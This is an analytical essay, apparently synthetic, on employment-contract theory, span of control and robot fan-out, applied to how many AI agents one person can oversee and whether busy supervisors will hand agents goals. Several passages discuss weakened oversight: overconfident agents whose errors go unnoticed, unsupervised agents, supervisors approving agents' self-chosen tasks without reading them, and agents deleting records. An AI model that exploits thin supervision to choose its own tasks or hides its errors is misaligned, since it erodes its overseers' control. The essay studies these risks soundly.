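# Limited Human Attention and the Pressure to Give AI Agents Goals Instead of Tasks

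## What an employer's directions do

An employee agrees to do what an employer asks, within limits, in return for pay. This arrangement suits work that nobody can list in advance. An office that hires a clerk in January does not know which letters it will have to send in June, so it assigns them as the need arises. Economists have studied employment since the 1930s, largely to explain why firms exist. Their theories are also relevant to AI agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions with tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, to complete a piece of work.

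One person can start many AI agents at once, and an agent may finish its task and need another within minutes. The supervisor, who directs and checks the work from day to day, then has to check the finished work and pick the next task. Often the supervisor is also the principal, meaning the person or organisation for whom the agent works and who has the right to direct it. Sometimes the supervisor is a manager acting for the principal. A supervisor who runs short of attention could give the agents goals instead of picking their tasks. Scarce attention may force supervisors to do this, people may find ways to go on directing the work, or supervisors may give agents goals only within fixed limits. Each possibility depends on what an employer's directions contribute, and the economics of employment is fairly precise about that.

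### A contract to obey, within limits

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why firms replace prices with orders. Economists held that prices draw labour to where it is most useful, but a workman who moves from one department of a factory to another goes "because he is ordered to do so", not because a price has changed.

Coase's answer was that using a market costs something. Buyers have to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. Employment replaces these many contracts with one. The worker agrees to obey an entrepreneur's directions within certain limits in return for pay, and the contract needs to state only those limits. Coase remarked in a footnote that a contract without limits would be voluntary slavery, and he cited a legal authority who held such a contract void.

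His second reason is that forecasting is difficult, so the longer a contract runs, the less able the buyer is to specify what the other side should do. The supplier may not mind which of several courses the buyer chooses, but the buyer cares a good deal and does not yet know which one to want. So the two sides describe the service in general terms and leave the details for the buyer to decide later.

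Coase then checked his definition against the English law of master and servant. The dominant feature there was the master's right to tell the servant when to work, what to do and how to do it. An independent contractor promised a result and arranged his own work to produce it. Coase did not think the line between servant and contractor was sharp, since the amount of direction can vary from case to case. He also thought that directing had costs, which could rise as an entrepreneur took on more to organise, and this is how his theory accounts for limits on the number of workers.

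### Simon's two contracts

Coase made the argument in words, and Simon (1951) turned it into a model in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*. The model shows when two rational parties would prefer employment to an ordinary sale, and what limits they would place on the employer's authority. 鵜野 (2020) sets out the derivation step by step in a detailed Japanese review, *雇用契約は売買契約とどう違うのか* (How Does an Employment Contract Differ from a Sales Contract?).

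The model has a boss, a worker and a set of possible actions. Each action x specifies a task and how fast and how carefully the worker does it. Under a sales contract, the two parties agree now on one x and a price. Under an employment contract, they agree on a wage and a set of actions, and the boss picks x from the set later. Simon called this set the area, or zone, of acceptance, because the employee agrees in advance to follow any instruction within it.

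Each party's payoff has two parts, one for the work and one for the money:

- boss: S1 = F1(x) − a1·w
- worker: S2 = F2(x) + a2·w

Here w is the wage, F1(x) is what the action is worth to the boss, and F2(x), which is zero or negative, is its burden on the worker. The positive numbers a1 and a2 measure how much each party cares about money. Both payoffs are zero if the parties sign nothing, so a deal is possible only if some wage gives each party a payoff of at least zero.

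Adding a2 times the boss's payoff to a1 times the worker's cancels out the wage, w. The sum is T(x) = a2·F1(x) + a1·F2(x), a joint value that depends only on the action, x. If everyone knows F1 and F2 in advance, it is sensible to find the x with the highest T and then negotiate w. This is a sales contract and doesn't require a boss.

Now suppose the parties do not yet know how much each action will be worth. A sales contract can still name the action with the highest expected T, but employment lets the boss choose after learning the values. In the two-task version of the model, 鵜野 compares a sale of task A, the better one on average, with an employment contract that covers both A and B. They differ only when B turns out to be worth more to the boss than A. Employment then adds a2 times the boss's gain from switching to B, minus a1 times any extra burden on the worker. If the worker has no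 preference between the tasks, this amount cannot be negative. It grows as either task's value becomes harder to predict and shrinks as B's average value falls further below A's.

Simon (1978), in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, his Nobel lecture, explained the result with the example of a secretary. It matters both that the employer does not know at the time of hiring which letters will need typing and that the secretary has no great preference for one letter over another. Simon compared the arrangement to holding money instead of fixed assets, because when the future is uncertain it is better to keep resources flexible, in this case the worker's time.

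Flexibility is useful, but the boss's choice is still limited to a zone of tasks because the wage is settled before the boss chooses. The boss then does best by maximising F1 alone, and will order a task that brings a small gain even if it burdens the worker much more. A worker who expects this will insist on ruling some tasks out, or on higher pay. According to 鵜野, a boss who could be trusted to weigh the worker's burden would need no limits, and both sides would gain from leaving the set open. Simon thought that a boss could benefit from such trust in a long relationship, because workers who trust the boss will accept a lower wage when the contract is renewed.

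The model also has room for the worker's own choices. Simon sorted the terms of an employment contract into those the contract fixes, those it leaves to the employer and those it leaves to the worker. Fixing a term makes sense when the parties' interests clash sharply over it or when there is little uncertainty about its best value. Otherwise, the decision should go to whichever side loses more from a poor choice. Discretion, the set of choices a worker may make without asking, was therefore part of the theory of employment from early on. The theory assigns discretion based on how much each side has at stake and does not account for how much time the boss has.

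### What happens when the directions thin out

An invented numerical example, not one of Simon's, illustrates this. Three tasks are possible. One will turn out to be worth 10 to the employer and the others 2 each, and beforehand each task is equally likely to be the valuable one. Any task costs the worker 3. Both sides value money equally, so the joint yield is the value of the work minus its cost.

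If a contract names the task in advance, the task will be the valuable one a third of the time, so the average value is (10 + 2 + 2)/3 = 4.67 and the average gain is 4.67 − 3 = 1.67. If the employer instead waits to see which task is valuable and then directs the worker to it, the gain is 10 − 3 = 7. Waiting also makes it easier to agree on a wage, because any wage between 3 and 10 leaves both sides better off, compared with only 3 to 4.67 on average when the contract names the task.

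The whole gain from directing comes from uncertainty. If the valuable task is worth 6 and the others 4, the average value is still 4.67, but directing adds only 1.33 instead of the earlier 5.33.

The employer and the worker together can do better with a narrower zone of acceptance. Suppose one task in the example costs the worker 15 instead of 3. An employer free to order any task will still order that one whenever it is the one worth 10, and the average yield over all cases falls to 10 − 7 = 3. If the contract excludes that task, the employer sometimes has to settle for work worth 2, but the average yield is 4.33.

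So far, the employer in Simon's model has made every choice, reviewing all the possible actions once the facts are known and picking the best. The model doesn't account for the attention this takes. Suppose instead that the employer has enough attention to direct only a share a of the choices, and that the worker does a default task, fixed in advance, for the rest. The yield is then 4.67 + 5.33a − 3. If the worker waits for instructions instead of doing the default task, producing nothing and bearing no cost while waiting, the yield is 7a.

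| Share of choices directed (a) | Worker follows a default | Worker waits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.67 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 3.00 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 4.33 | 3.50 |
| 0.75 | 5.67 | 5.25 |
| 1 | 7.00 | 7.00 |

The contract in every row covers the same wage and the same three tasks, yet the yield ranges from 0 to 7. The contract limits what the employer may ask, but the employer's directions determine what the worker does. *L'autorité ne fait pas le contrat de travail* (Chaserant, 2010) describes Simon's contract as an ordinary spot contract joined to a call option on the employee's tasks. The option gives the employer a right to choose tasks later, but the employer gains nothing from it if they never choose.

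The table omits a third option for a worker without directions, which is to choose its own task. A worker who can spot the valuable task and wants to do it yields 7 without any direction, while one who picks blindly does no better than the default. Whether handing over the choice beats partial direction therefore depends on the worker's knowledge and aims as much as on the supervisor's time.

In Simon's model, the zone of acceptance protects the worker by ruling out orders that would be too burdensome. It helps less when the worker chooses the tasks, because the employer then needs protection from the worker's choices, and the zone was not drawn up for that purpose. A secretary may have agreed to type any letter the employer dictates, but that doesn't mean the employer would be content for the secretary to send any letter. With an AI agent, the gap between the tasks it would accept and the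 tasks the principal would want done may be wider. If no task burdens the agent more than another, it has no reason of its own to want a narrow zone, so every limit has to come from the principal.

### Why the worker obeys, and who should choose

Later economists have found Simon's account weak on why the worker obeys and on whether an employer needs authority to adapt. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that an employer's authority was a delusion, since a worker is as free to refuse as a shopkeeper is.

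Raith (2023), in *Employee or Contractor?*, models an employer who cannot enforce obedience in court and can only dismiss the worker. The worker obeys to keep a job that pays somewhat more than is needed to compensate for the work, so the employer has to pay what Raith calls an obedience wage premium. An AI agent draws no wage, so it cannot be fear of losing one that makes it follow instructions.

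Raith disagrees with Coase and Simon more directly on adaptation. An independent computer specialist will look after a client's database instead of its website if the database needs attention this week, and so will an employed specialist. But the contractor may decline the request or ask for more money, whereas the employee has promised to be available at an agreed wage. *Employment as a Relational Obligation to Work* (Raith 2021), which presents an earlier version of the theory, describes the difference by what happens if bargaining fails: under spot contracting no work takes place, while under employment the worker does what the employer ordered. This is a good objection to the claim that only employers can redirect work. It does not refute the three-task example, because a client who never asks for the database work will not get it from a contractor either.

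Raith's model also allows an employee to choose the tasks while remaining obliged to work. This is efficient when tasks differ more in how burdensome they are to the worker than in how much they benefit the employer, a condition close to Simon's rule about who loses more from a poor choice. Even then, the employer may prefer to keep control. A worker with more say would accept less pay, but lower pay also weakens the reason to obey, so the employer cannot keep much of the saving. This obstacle does not arise with a worker who receives no wage, such as an AI agent.

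Courts normally expect the parties to a contract to settle at the outset what they will exchange. A legal analysis from the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, argues that at-will employment, which either side may end at any time, lacks this bargain because the employee lets the employer choose it later. Simon himself came to think that economists explained too much through contracts and incentives. In *Organizations and Markets* (1991), he complained that their theories ignored authority, coordination and identification, which is people's tendency to adopt an organisation's aims as their own. Identification matters most when an employer gives few directions, because it shapes what employees do without them.

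### Directions, broad goals and open-ended goals

A direction is an instruction that picks one task for the worker to do next, such as "Answer this letter." A broad goal names an outcome and leaves the choice of tasks to the worker, such as "Clear the backlog of letters by Friday, during office hours, and promise no refunds without approval." An open-ended goal is a broad goal with no stated end point and no fixed limit on time, resources or means, such as "Keep the customers happy" if the employer adds nothing to it.

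An instruction's scope, meaning the hours a skilled person would need to carry it out, doesn't determine whether it is a direction or a goal. "Translate this manual" may take two hundred hours, but it is still a direction because the employer has picked the task. "Get this web page to load in under a second" is a broad goal, even though it may take only two hours. So an AI agent that works all day on one instruction has not necessarily been given a goal.

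A worker given a broad goal also gains some say over what counts as progress. Simon saw this in Milwaukee in the 1930s, where the school board and the city's public works department jointly managed the playgrounds. The heads of the two agencies appeared to agree on the objectives of the recreation programme, but they quarrelled continually over how to divide the money between maintenance and play supervision. One saw a playground as a green oasis in a crowded city, while the other saw it as a place where children could play together with adult guidance. Neither could measure what an extra dollar did for the shared objective, so each judged spending by a smaller goal that he could connect to actions. Simon thought this happened everywhere in organisations, and he listed replacing abstract goals with tangible, measurable subgoals among the standard ways people cope with problems too complex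 to solve outright.

A supervisor can do that translation before handing over the work, by stating what the finished result looks like and what the worker may spend on it. The goal can still be broad, but the worker can tell when it has been met. If the goal is open-ended, the worker has to do the translation and keep doing it, because no result completes the goal.

Broad goals in this sense have long been common. Coase's independent contractor has one, because he must produce a result and his job ends when he has produced it. Open-ended goals are harder to find in working life. The head of a large company perhaps comes closest to having one, though a board and a budget usually set limits. The prediction that busy supervisors will give AI agents broad goals is therefore much weaker than the prediction that they will give them open-ended ones, and evidence for the weaker prediction does not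 by itself support the stronger one.

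## How many workers one person can direct

An employer who runs short of attention directs only part of the work, so it matters how many workers one person can direct. Management writers call the number of workers who report to one supervisor the span of control, and they have argued about its limits for about a century. Roboticists later faced the same problem with machines.

### Counting relationships

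Sir Ian Hamilton, a British general, wrote in 1921 that an average human brain can handle three to six other brains. Armies had long followed a similar rule. Graicunas (1937) tried to explain it with arithmetic in *Relationship in Organization*, a paper first published in 1933.

His point was that a supervisor has more to keep track of than a list of subordinates. If Tom supervises Dick and Harry, he deals with each of them alone. But he also deals with Dick when Harry is in the room and with Harry when Dick is, and people behave differently in company. And what Dick and Harry think of each other affects any work they do together in Tom's absence. That makes six relationships for two subordinates. For n subordinates, the count is the sum of:

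- n direct relationships, one with each subordinate
- n(n − 1) cross relationships, for what each subordinate thinks of each of the others
- n(2^(n−1) − 1) group relationships, for each subordinate in the company of every possible combination of the others

The total number of relationships for n subordinates is n(2^(n−1) + n − 1). This gives 44 for four subordinates, 100 for five, 222 for six and 24,708 for twelve. A fifth subordinate therefore increases the number by 127 per cent. Graicunas compared this with a 20 per cent gain in working capacity, but going from four workers to five is a gain of 25 per cent.

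Graicunas concluded that a supervisor should have at most five subordinates, and probably only four. This limit comes from his assumption that one person can watch at most 12 cross relationships and 28 group relationships, exactly the numbers that four subordinates produce, rather than from his formula. He also counted pairs and groups more than once. If each counts only once, five subordinates produce 41 relationships instead of 100. The total still grows very fast, but only because it includes every possible group, most of which will never meet.

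Graicunas made an exception that is now the more useful part of the paper. He thought cross and group relationships mattered much less when subordinates work independently, as in routine jobs at the bottom of an organisation. Even a general could manage six subordinates if three of them led similar infantry brigades that had no regular dealings with one another. The same distinction applies to AI agents. A supervisor has ten things to follow when ten agents translate unrelated manuals, but many more when they all change the same program, because one agent's change can break another's work.

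### Fewer subordinates means more levels

Herbert Simon thought this whole kind of advice was unsound. *The Proverbs of Administration* (Simon, 1946), published five years before his model of employment, compared the accepted principles of management to proverbs, which tend to come in contradictory pairs. One principle was to keep the span of control small. Doing so creates more levels, which conflicts with another principle he considered just as plausible, that of keeping down the number of levels a matter must pass through before anyone acts on it.

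Simon illustrated the conflict with two proposals for the same small health department, each of which sounds sensible when read alone. The first describes a department where eleven employees all report to the health officer, who is overloaded with detail. It would appoint a chief inspector and a head nurse to supervise some of them. The second describes a department that already has those two posts, with delays, repeated reviews and well-trained staff who spend their time on administration. It would abolish the posts so that nine people report to the health officer directly.

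An organisation with 4,096 workers and a span of four at every level needs 1,365 supervisors in six levels. With a span of sixteen, it needs 273 supervisors in three levels. The narrower span gives each supervisor fewer people to watch, but a question that concerns two distant workers may have to go up six levels to reach someone with authority over both.

Simon accepted that a supervisor with too many subordinates loses control over them, but he complained that advocates of a small span of control had proposed three, five and even eleven without explaining how they arrived at the number. Economists later tried to supply that reasoning. *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy*, a model that Keren and Levhari published in 1979, finds the spans that minimise the combined cost of supervisors' wages and slow decisions. In general, spans should widen towards the bottom of the hierarchy,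 and the difference between levels should be smaller when delay matters more compared with wages. The best span depends on these costs, so no single number suits every organisation.

### Spans in firms today

American managers now have far wider spans on average than Graicunas advised, although the typical manager is only at or just above his maximum of five. The polling company Gallup asks managers how many people report to them, and Harter, in *Span of Control*, gives an average of 12.1 for 2025, up from 10.9 a year earlier and nearly 50 per cent higher than in 2013. The median has stayed at about five or six. A minority of very large teams accounts for the gap:

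| People reporting to the manager | Share of managers |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | 37% |
| Fewer than 10 (includes the row above) | 66% |
| 10 to 24 | 22% |
| 25 or more | 13% |

The managers in the last row are few, but they manage at least a quarter of the employees in these teams. The number of workers per manager also seems to be rising in small firms, from a lower starting point. Success, a business magazine, reports that the payroll company Gusto found nearly six workers for each manager in 8,500 small businesses in 2025, up from just over three in 2019.

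According to Harter, 97 per cent of these managers also do some work of their own, which takes up a median of 40 per cent of their time. In a 40-hour week, that leaves 24 hours for managing other people. A manager with six subordinates could give each of them four hours, while one with 25 could give each just under an hour.

An hour a week may be enough for some purposes. Gallup found that about seven in ten employees who strongly agreed that they had received meaningful feedback in the past week were highly engaged with their work, whatever the size of their team. Only one in four of the other employees were engaged. Harter suggests that 15 to 30 minutes per person is enough for this kind of conversation. But engagement measures how employees feel about their jobs, and is weak evidence of whether they did the right work. In teams of 20 or more, the connection between engagement and productivity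 varied by industry.

The survey is good evidence that one person can have 25 subordinates, but weak evidence that one person can direct 25 by picking each one's next task. A manager with an hour a week for each subordinate can pick tasks only if the tasks are long or the employees find most of their own work. An AI agent that finishes each task in minutes would need new ones so often that it would use up its weekly hour on the first morning.

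### Answering only the hard questions

A supervisor can direct more workers if they handle what they can and ask for help only with difficult cases. The economist Luis Garicano built a model of firms on this idea in 2000. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) uses a simple version with two levels.

Each worker takes on one problem per unit of time. The worker solves a share F of these problems and passes the remaining 1 − F to the supervisor. Each question takes up a fraction h of the supervisor's unit of time, whether or not the supervisor turns out to know the answer. With n workers, there are n(1 − F) questions, and they take h·n(1 − F) of the supervisor's time. The supervisor has one unit of time to give, so the largest possible span is

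n = 1/(h(1 − F)).

Suppose a problem takes a worker an eight-hour day and h is 0.2, so that each question takes 96 minutes of the supervisor's time. The supervisor can help 10 workers if they solve half of their problems alone, and 50 if they solve 90% alone. Raising F, the share of problems workers solve alone, increases the span most when F is already high. An increase from 0.5 to 0.55 adds about one worker, while an increase from 0.9 to 0.95 adds 50.

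The arrangement raises output because it spares the most knowledgeable person routine work. If ten workers can each solve half of all problems and an expert can solve nine-tenths, the eleven of them working separately solve 5.9 problems per unit of time on average. If the expert stops taking on problems and only answers questions, the ten workers solve five themselves and four more with the expert's help, for a total of nine.

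The employer in Simon's model picks the workers' tasks, whereas the supervisor in Garicano's answers workers' questions about tasks they already have. Ide and Talamàs note that their model does not specify where the work comes from. A span of 50 therefore means that one person can help 50 workers when they get stuck, but that person may not be able to decide what all 50 should do next.

The formula also assumes that workers who cannot solve a problem always recognise this and can ask for help. AI agents may not be so reliable. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, cites research showing that current AI models are prone to overconfidence even when they are wrong. An agent that confidently hands in a wrong answer asks no question and takes none of the supervisor's time, so the span looks larger than it is, but someone must later find the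 error or bear its consequences.

### When AI joins the hierarchy

Ide and Talamàs add AI to Garicano's model as a technology that turns computing power into agents, all with the same knowledge. An agent can work under a human supervisor, answer questions from human workers or work alone. As with a human worker, F is the share of problems an agent can solve by itself, so the formula for the span does not change.

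Ide and Talamàs assume that computing power is plentiful compared with human time, partly because AI models process information and generate outputs 10 to 100 times faster than people, a figure they take from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. There are then more agents than people can supervise, so the surplus agents work alone. When one of them meets a problem it cannot solve, nobody helps and the problem produces nothing. One response to scarce human attention in the model, then, is to leave many agents unsupervised. This is workable there because the only loss from an unsolved problem is the output it would have produced. The model doesn't include agents that do damage, such as deleting a customer's records.

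AI can widen or narrow a supervisor's span, the number of workers they direct. Ide and Talamàs call an AI basic if it knows as much as people who were workers before it arrived, and advanced if it knows as much as people who were supervisors. Basic AI narrows the spans of the most knowledgeable supervisors because they used to help the best human workers, who rarely needed help, and now help AI agents that need it more often. Less knowledgeable supervisors get wider spans because their new workers are better than their old ones. With advanced AI, everyone who remains a supervisor has a wider span.

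In their illustrations, Ide and Talamàs set h at 0.5 and spread knowledge evenly across the population, from people who can solve no problems to people who can solve all of them. Before AI, the most knowledgeable supervisor has a span of about 8.5, with workers who solve about 76 per cent of their problems. A basic AI that solves 42.5 per cent reduces this supervisor's span to about 3.5, while an advanced AI that solves 85 per cent raises it to about 13. A wide span in this model is only a result of having workers who seldom need help. The supervisor still gains from basic AI, despite the narrower span, because the agents are cheap compared with the people they replace.

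These spans count agents in human terms. Ide and Talamàs measure computing power in units of human time, so one agent is equivalent to one person with the same knowledge. An agent that works ten times as fast meets ten times as many problems in a day and asks ten times as many questions. If v is its speed relative to a person, the number of agents that one supervisor can help is 1/(v·h(1 − F)). With h at 0.2, this gives:

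| Share of problems solved alone (F) | Span at human speed | Span at ten times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 500 | 50 |

A supervisor who can direct 50 people who each solve nine-tenths of their problems can direct only five agents that are equally able but ten times as fast, because each agent raises questions ten times as often. The five agents do as much work as the 50 people, so the supervisor's total output stays the same. It rises only if the agents solve a larger share of problems themselves or each question takes less of the supervisor's time.

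The model ranks everyone's knowledge on a single scale, so a supervisor can solve everything a less knowledgeable worker can, and more. That is a strong assumption when people work with AI. *The Turing Valley* (2024) assumes that solving a problem takes two kinds of knowledge, and an AI may have more of one and less of the other than its supervisor. Together they can solve problems that neither could solve alone. But the supervisor may be unable to judge some of the AI's work, which cannot happen if the supervisor always knows more.

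### How long a machine can be left alone

Roboticists wanted to know how many robots one person could run. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich proposed a measure based on two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can keep working acceptably after its operator turns to something else. Interaction effort is roughly how much time the operator spends on the robot before leaving it again.

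A robot that takes one minute to instruct and then runs for nine minutes demands a tenth of the operator's attention. The operator can therefore run ten of them. Olsen and Goodrich call this number the fan-out, and in general it is

fan-out = (interaction effort + neglect time)/interaction effort = 1 + neglect time/interaction effort.

Driving a car is one extreme. A driver can hardly look away, so neglect time is close to zero and the fan-out is about one. *Fan-out*, a 2004 follow-up by Olsen and Wood, gives the opposite example of a factory robot, which may take a day to set up but then runs for days or months.

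Neglect time depends on a machine's speed as well as its ability. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer could lengthen a robot's neglect time by slowing it down, because the robot would take longer to reach the next place where it needs help. Conversely, if one AI agent is ten times as fast as another but no better at working without help, it needs instructions ten times as often.

Greater independence can also take more of a supervisor's time than it saves. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that accepts a formal logical description of its surroundings and of the behaviour its operator wants. The robot might then work alone for a long time, but the operator could spend so long writing the description that the fan-out would fall. A similar problem could arise if an AI agent's supervisor spends an hour writing instructions to avoid ten short interruptions.

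Operators got less out of their robots than the simple formula implied. Olsen and Wood first estimated neglect time by placing simulated robots at random in an artificial landscape and timing how long each one kept making progress. These estimates were consistently too high. Video recordings showed that operators stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end. Operators also gave robots shorter-term goals than they could have handled, because they did not trust the robots to sort out small problems. The time a machine can work alone is therefore an upper limit on how long people will leave it alone, at least until they have reason to trust it.

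Interaction time is likely to grow with the number of robots. Olsen and Wood divide it into checking which robot needs attention, recalling what that robot was doing, working out what it should do next and giving the command. In their experience, giving the command was a minor part of the total. The first two parts should take longer with more robots to check and more situations to recall, and faster typing or voice commands would not help much with either.

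According to Tomašev and colleagues, researchers still have to establish how many AI agents an expert can oversee reliably, without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. They expect the answer to depend on the goal, the field, and how serious a mistake would be. This is a harder standard than fan-out, which measures how many machines are busy but not whether anyone would notice if one were doing damage.

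### How much work each instruction must contain

Fan-out can be turned around to ask how large an instruction must be for a given number of agents. Suppose that a supervisor directs N agents in turn, and that each direction takes d hours of the supervisor's time. After directing the first agent, the supervisor directs the other N − 1, which takes (N − 1)·d hours. The first agent needs enough work to last until the supervisor returns. If it works at v times the speed of a skilled person, it will get through (N − 1)·v·d hours of human work in that time. The scope of each instruction, S, measured in hours of skilled human work, must therefore be

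S = (N − 1)·v·d.

For ten agents working at ten times human speed, with six minutes per direction, S is 9 × 10 × 0.1, or nine hours. Each agent finishes nine hours of human work in 54 minutes, just as the supervisor returns to it. The next table shows the required scope, in hours of human work, for other numbers of agents and other speeds, still with six minutes per direction.

| Agents (N) | Human speed | 10 times human speed | 100 times human speed |
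|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 4 | 40 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 9 | 90 |
| 50 | 4.9 | 49 | 490 |

At human speed, a supervisor could keep 50 agents busy if each instruction covered about five hours of human work. At a hundred times human speed, each instruction would have to cover more than a working day to keep just two agents busy. The last column probably overstates how much each instruction must cover for most work, since the 10-to-100 range describes how fast AI models process information and generate outputs. An agent that has to wait for a test to run, or start again after a mistake, finishes jobs more slowly than it generates text, so v in the formula should be the speed at which the agent finishes work.

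A supervisor with enough nine-hour translations to assign could keep all ten agents busy just by giving directions. Smaller tasks reduce that number. Solving the formula for N gives 1 + S/(v·d), so with one-hour tasks, agents working at ten times human speed and six minutes per direction, one person can keep only two agents busy. Putting nine such tasks on a list does not raise that number if each still takes six minutes to specify, because the supervisor spends 54 minutes writing a list that an agent completes in 54 minutes.

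The work a supervisor gets from each minute of directing is therefore what matters. Supervisors can increase it by assigning longer tasks or by specifying many small tasks at once, for example with a broad goal. "Make every page on this site load in under a second" takes no longer to write for 500 pages than for five. A standing instruction, such as to translate each new manual on the day it arrives, can have the same effect without letting the agent choose its tasks. The formula has no term for whether the agent chooses its tasks, so it can show that instructions must cover more work but not that they must become goals.

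It also assumes that the supervisor spends no time checking and that the agents ask no questions. In practice, the supervisor has to look at what came back, which lengthens every round and may take longer as the scope grows. If each hour's worth of work also produces a question one time in ten, and each answer takes six minutes, then an instruction covering nine hours' worth of work requires an average of 5.4 minutes of answers on top of the six minutes of directing. The number of agents one person can keep busy falls from ten to between five and six.

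The formula keeps directing time constant regardless of the number of agents, which Olsen and Wood give good reason to doubt. If every agent beyond the first added half a minute to each interaction, ten agents would need nearly sixteen hours of work per instruction instead of nine. The formula also treats the agents' tasks as independent, as in Graicunas's exception. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and if keeping each pair from interfering with each other took one minute per round, the supervisor's round would grow from 60 minutes to 105. If tasks are uneven, several agents may finish at once and have to wait for the supervisor, even if the average scope is right. With each of these corrections, a supervisor must either run fewer agents or give larger instructions.

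The remaining assumption, that the supervisor wants every agent busy, is the easiest to drop. A firm loses money when its employees wait for instructions, because it pays them anyway, but an idle AI agent may cost almost nothing. If each task would take a person an hour and directing it takes six minutes, a supervisor can start ten tasks an hour, which is ten hours of human work. Two agents working at ten times human speed can do all of it. Another 48 would add nothing, though leaving them idle would do little harm. A supervisor who is content with ten hours of work per hour doesn't need to give broader instructions. The pressure to do so comes from wanting more work done, or from competing with someone who gets more done.

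## The case that scarce attention forces people to hand over goals

A firm that keeps picking every task for its AI agents can fall behind a competitor that doesn't. Suppose the first firm gets ten hours of work for each hour it spends directing agents. Its rival starts fifty agents, each working at ten times human speed, tells them what outcome it wants and lets them find the work. The rival gets 500 hours of work in an hour. Even if four-fifths of that is useless, the remaining 100 hours are ten times what the first firm gets.

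People who think scarce attention will force supervisors to hand over goals only need to show that an agent's choices are better than what happens when the supervisor has no time to choose. The agent can still be worse at choosing tasks than a person would be.

### How good the worker's choices have to be

The three-task example shows how low this threshold can be. An employer who directs a share *a* of the choices and leaves the worker to follow a default for the rest gets an average yield of 4.67 + 5.33*a* − 3.

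Now suppose that the employer instead tells the worker the goal, which is to do whichever task is most valuable, and that the worker picks the right one with probability q. The right task is worth 10, a wrong one 2, and either costs the worker 3. The average yield is 10q + 2(1 − q) − 3, or 8q − 1, which beats partial direction when

q > (1 + 2a)/3.

An employer who can direct half of a worker's choices gains by handing over all of them only if the worker would pick correctly more than 67 per cent of the time. If the employer can direct only a tenth of the choices, the worker has to be right more than 40 per cent of the time, and picking blindly is already right 33 per cent of the time.

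So far, the worst a worker can do is waste effort. Some mistakes also do damage, as when an agent deletes records or sends a customer the wrong contract. Let L be the average loss per choice from serious mistakes that the employer's directions would have prevented. The yield from handing over the goal falls to 8q − 1 − L, and the threshold rises by L/8:

q > (1 + 2a)/3 + L/8.

If one choice in a hundred leads to a loss of 80, L is 0.8 and the threshold rises by 0.1. If the loss is 400, L is 4 and the threshold rises by 0.5. The table applies this to a supervisor who has time to pick 40 tasks a day. "Never" means that even a worker who always picks the best task would not do better than partial direction.

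| Choices that arise per day | Share directed (a) | q needed if L = 0 | q needed if L = 0.8 | q needed if L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | never | never | never |
| 80 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.77 | never |
| 160 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.60 | never |
| 400 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 4,000 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.84 |

The supervisor moves down the table as agents become more numerous or faster, and q rises as agents get better. The core of the argument is that both trends favour handing over the goal.

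But scarce attention lowers only the first part of the threshold, from 1 towards one-third, and leaves the L/8 unchanged. Once L reaches 5.33, which is a loss of 533 in one choice out of a hundred, even a supervisor with almost no time to direct anything does better with a default. The argument from scarcity is therefore strong only for work where mistakes do little harm, however busy the supervisor is.

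The formula also compares handing over every choice with handing over none. A supervisor could instead direct as many choices as time allows and let the worker make the rest. This does better than a default whenever q exceeds 1/3 + L/8, whatever the value of a. It also does better than handing over everything, because in this example the employer never picks wrongly. Any shortage of attention is therefore a reason to let a reasonably good worker make some choices, but not a reason to stop directing altogether. In practice, switching between directing some workers and leaving others alone also takes attention, which the model leaves out.

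### Who learns the facts first

In Simon's model, uncertainty makes it valuable for the employer to keep the choice of task, because the employer will find out which one is worth most. Canice Prendergast reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Tenuous Trade-off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) by assuming that the worker finds out first.

Economists expected firms to tie pay to results less often in risky settings, where a worker can lose money through bad luck. The evidence Prendergast collected, on executives, sharecroppers and franchisees among others, gave this little support, and some of it suggested the opposite. He argued that uncertainty changes who chooses the tasks. In a stable setting, the principal knows what the worker should do and can order it, check that it gets done and pay a fixed wage. In an uncertain one, the worker on the spot often knows better, so the principal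 leaves the choice to the worker and pays for results, which gives the worker a reason to choose well.

This is a better argument for giving AI agents goals than the general point that supervisors are busy. An agent that has just read an entire program, or a year of a customer's messages, may know which task matters most before its supervisor has opened the file. But the supervisor cannot pay an AI agent for results and needs another way to make sure it chooses well. Prendergast's argument also depends on the principal being able to measure the results, so it supports only goals with an outcome that someone can check, not open-ended ones.

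Supervisors may also lose control over the choice of tasks without deciding to give it up. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, 1997) distinguishes the right to make a decision from actual control over it. A superior who knows too little about a question tends to approve what the subordinate proposes, and overloaded superiors are in that position more often. If 50 agents each propose their next task and the supervisor clicks "approve" without reading, the agents are choosing the tasks, even though the supervisor still has the right to refuse.

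### Tools that wait for people

Some people have proposed avoiding this by building AI systems that only give advice and leave every action to a person. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that such systems would lose out to ones that act on their own. A tool that waits for approval works only as fast as the person approving, so anyone who removes the wait gets more from the same technology. Gwern also thought acting makes a system more capable, since it can choose which data to look at and which experiments to run, and learn from the results.

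The three-task example supports the first point. A worker who waits for instructions yields 7a, while one who picks blindly yields 1.67. If mistakes do no damage, even blind picking is better than waiting once the supervisor can direct fewer than 24 per cent of the choices. Gwern's second point is a reason to expect q to rise.

Still, a person can pick a task and let an agent work on it without waiting for approval at each step. The 200-hour translation of a manual, for example, doesn't require a person to approve each sentence. Gwern's argument is strong against approving every step, but it would take a further argument to justify letting agents choose the tasks.

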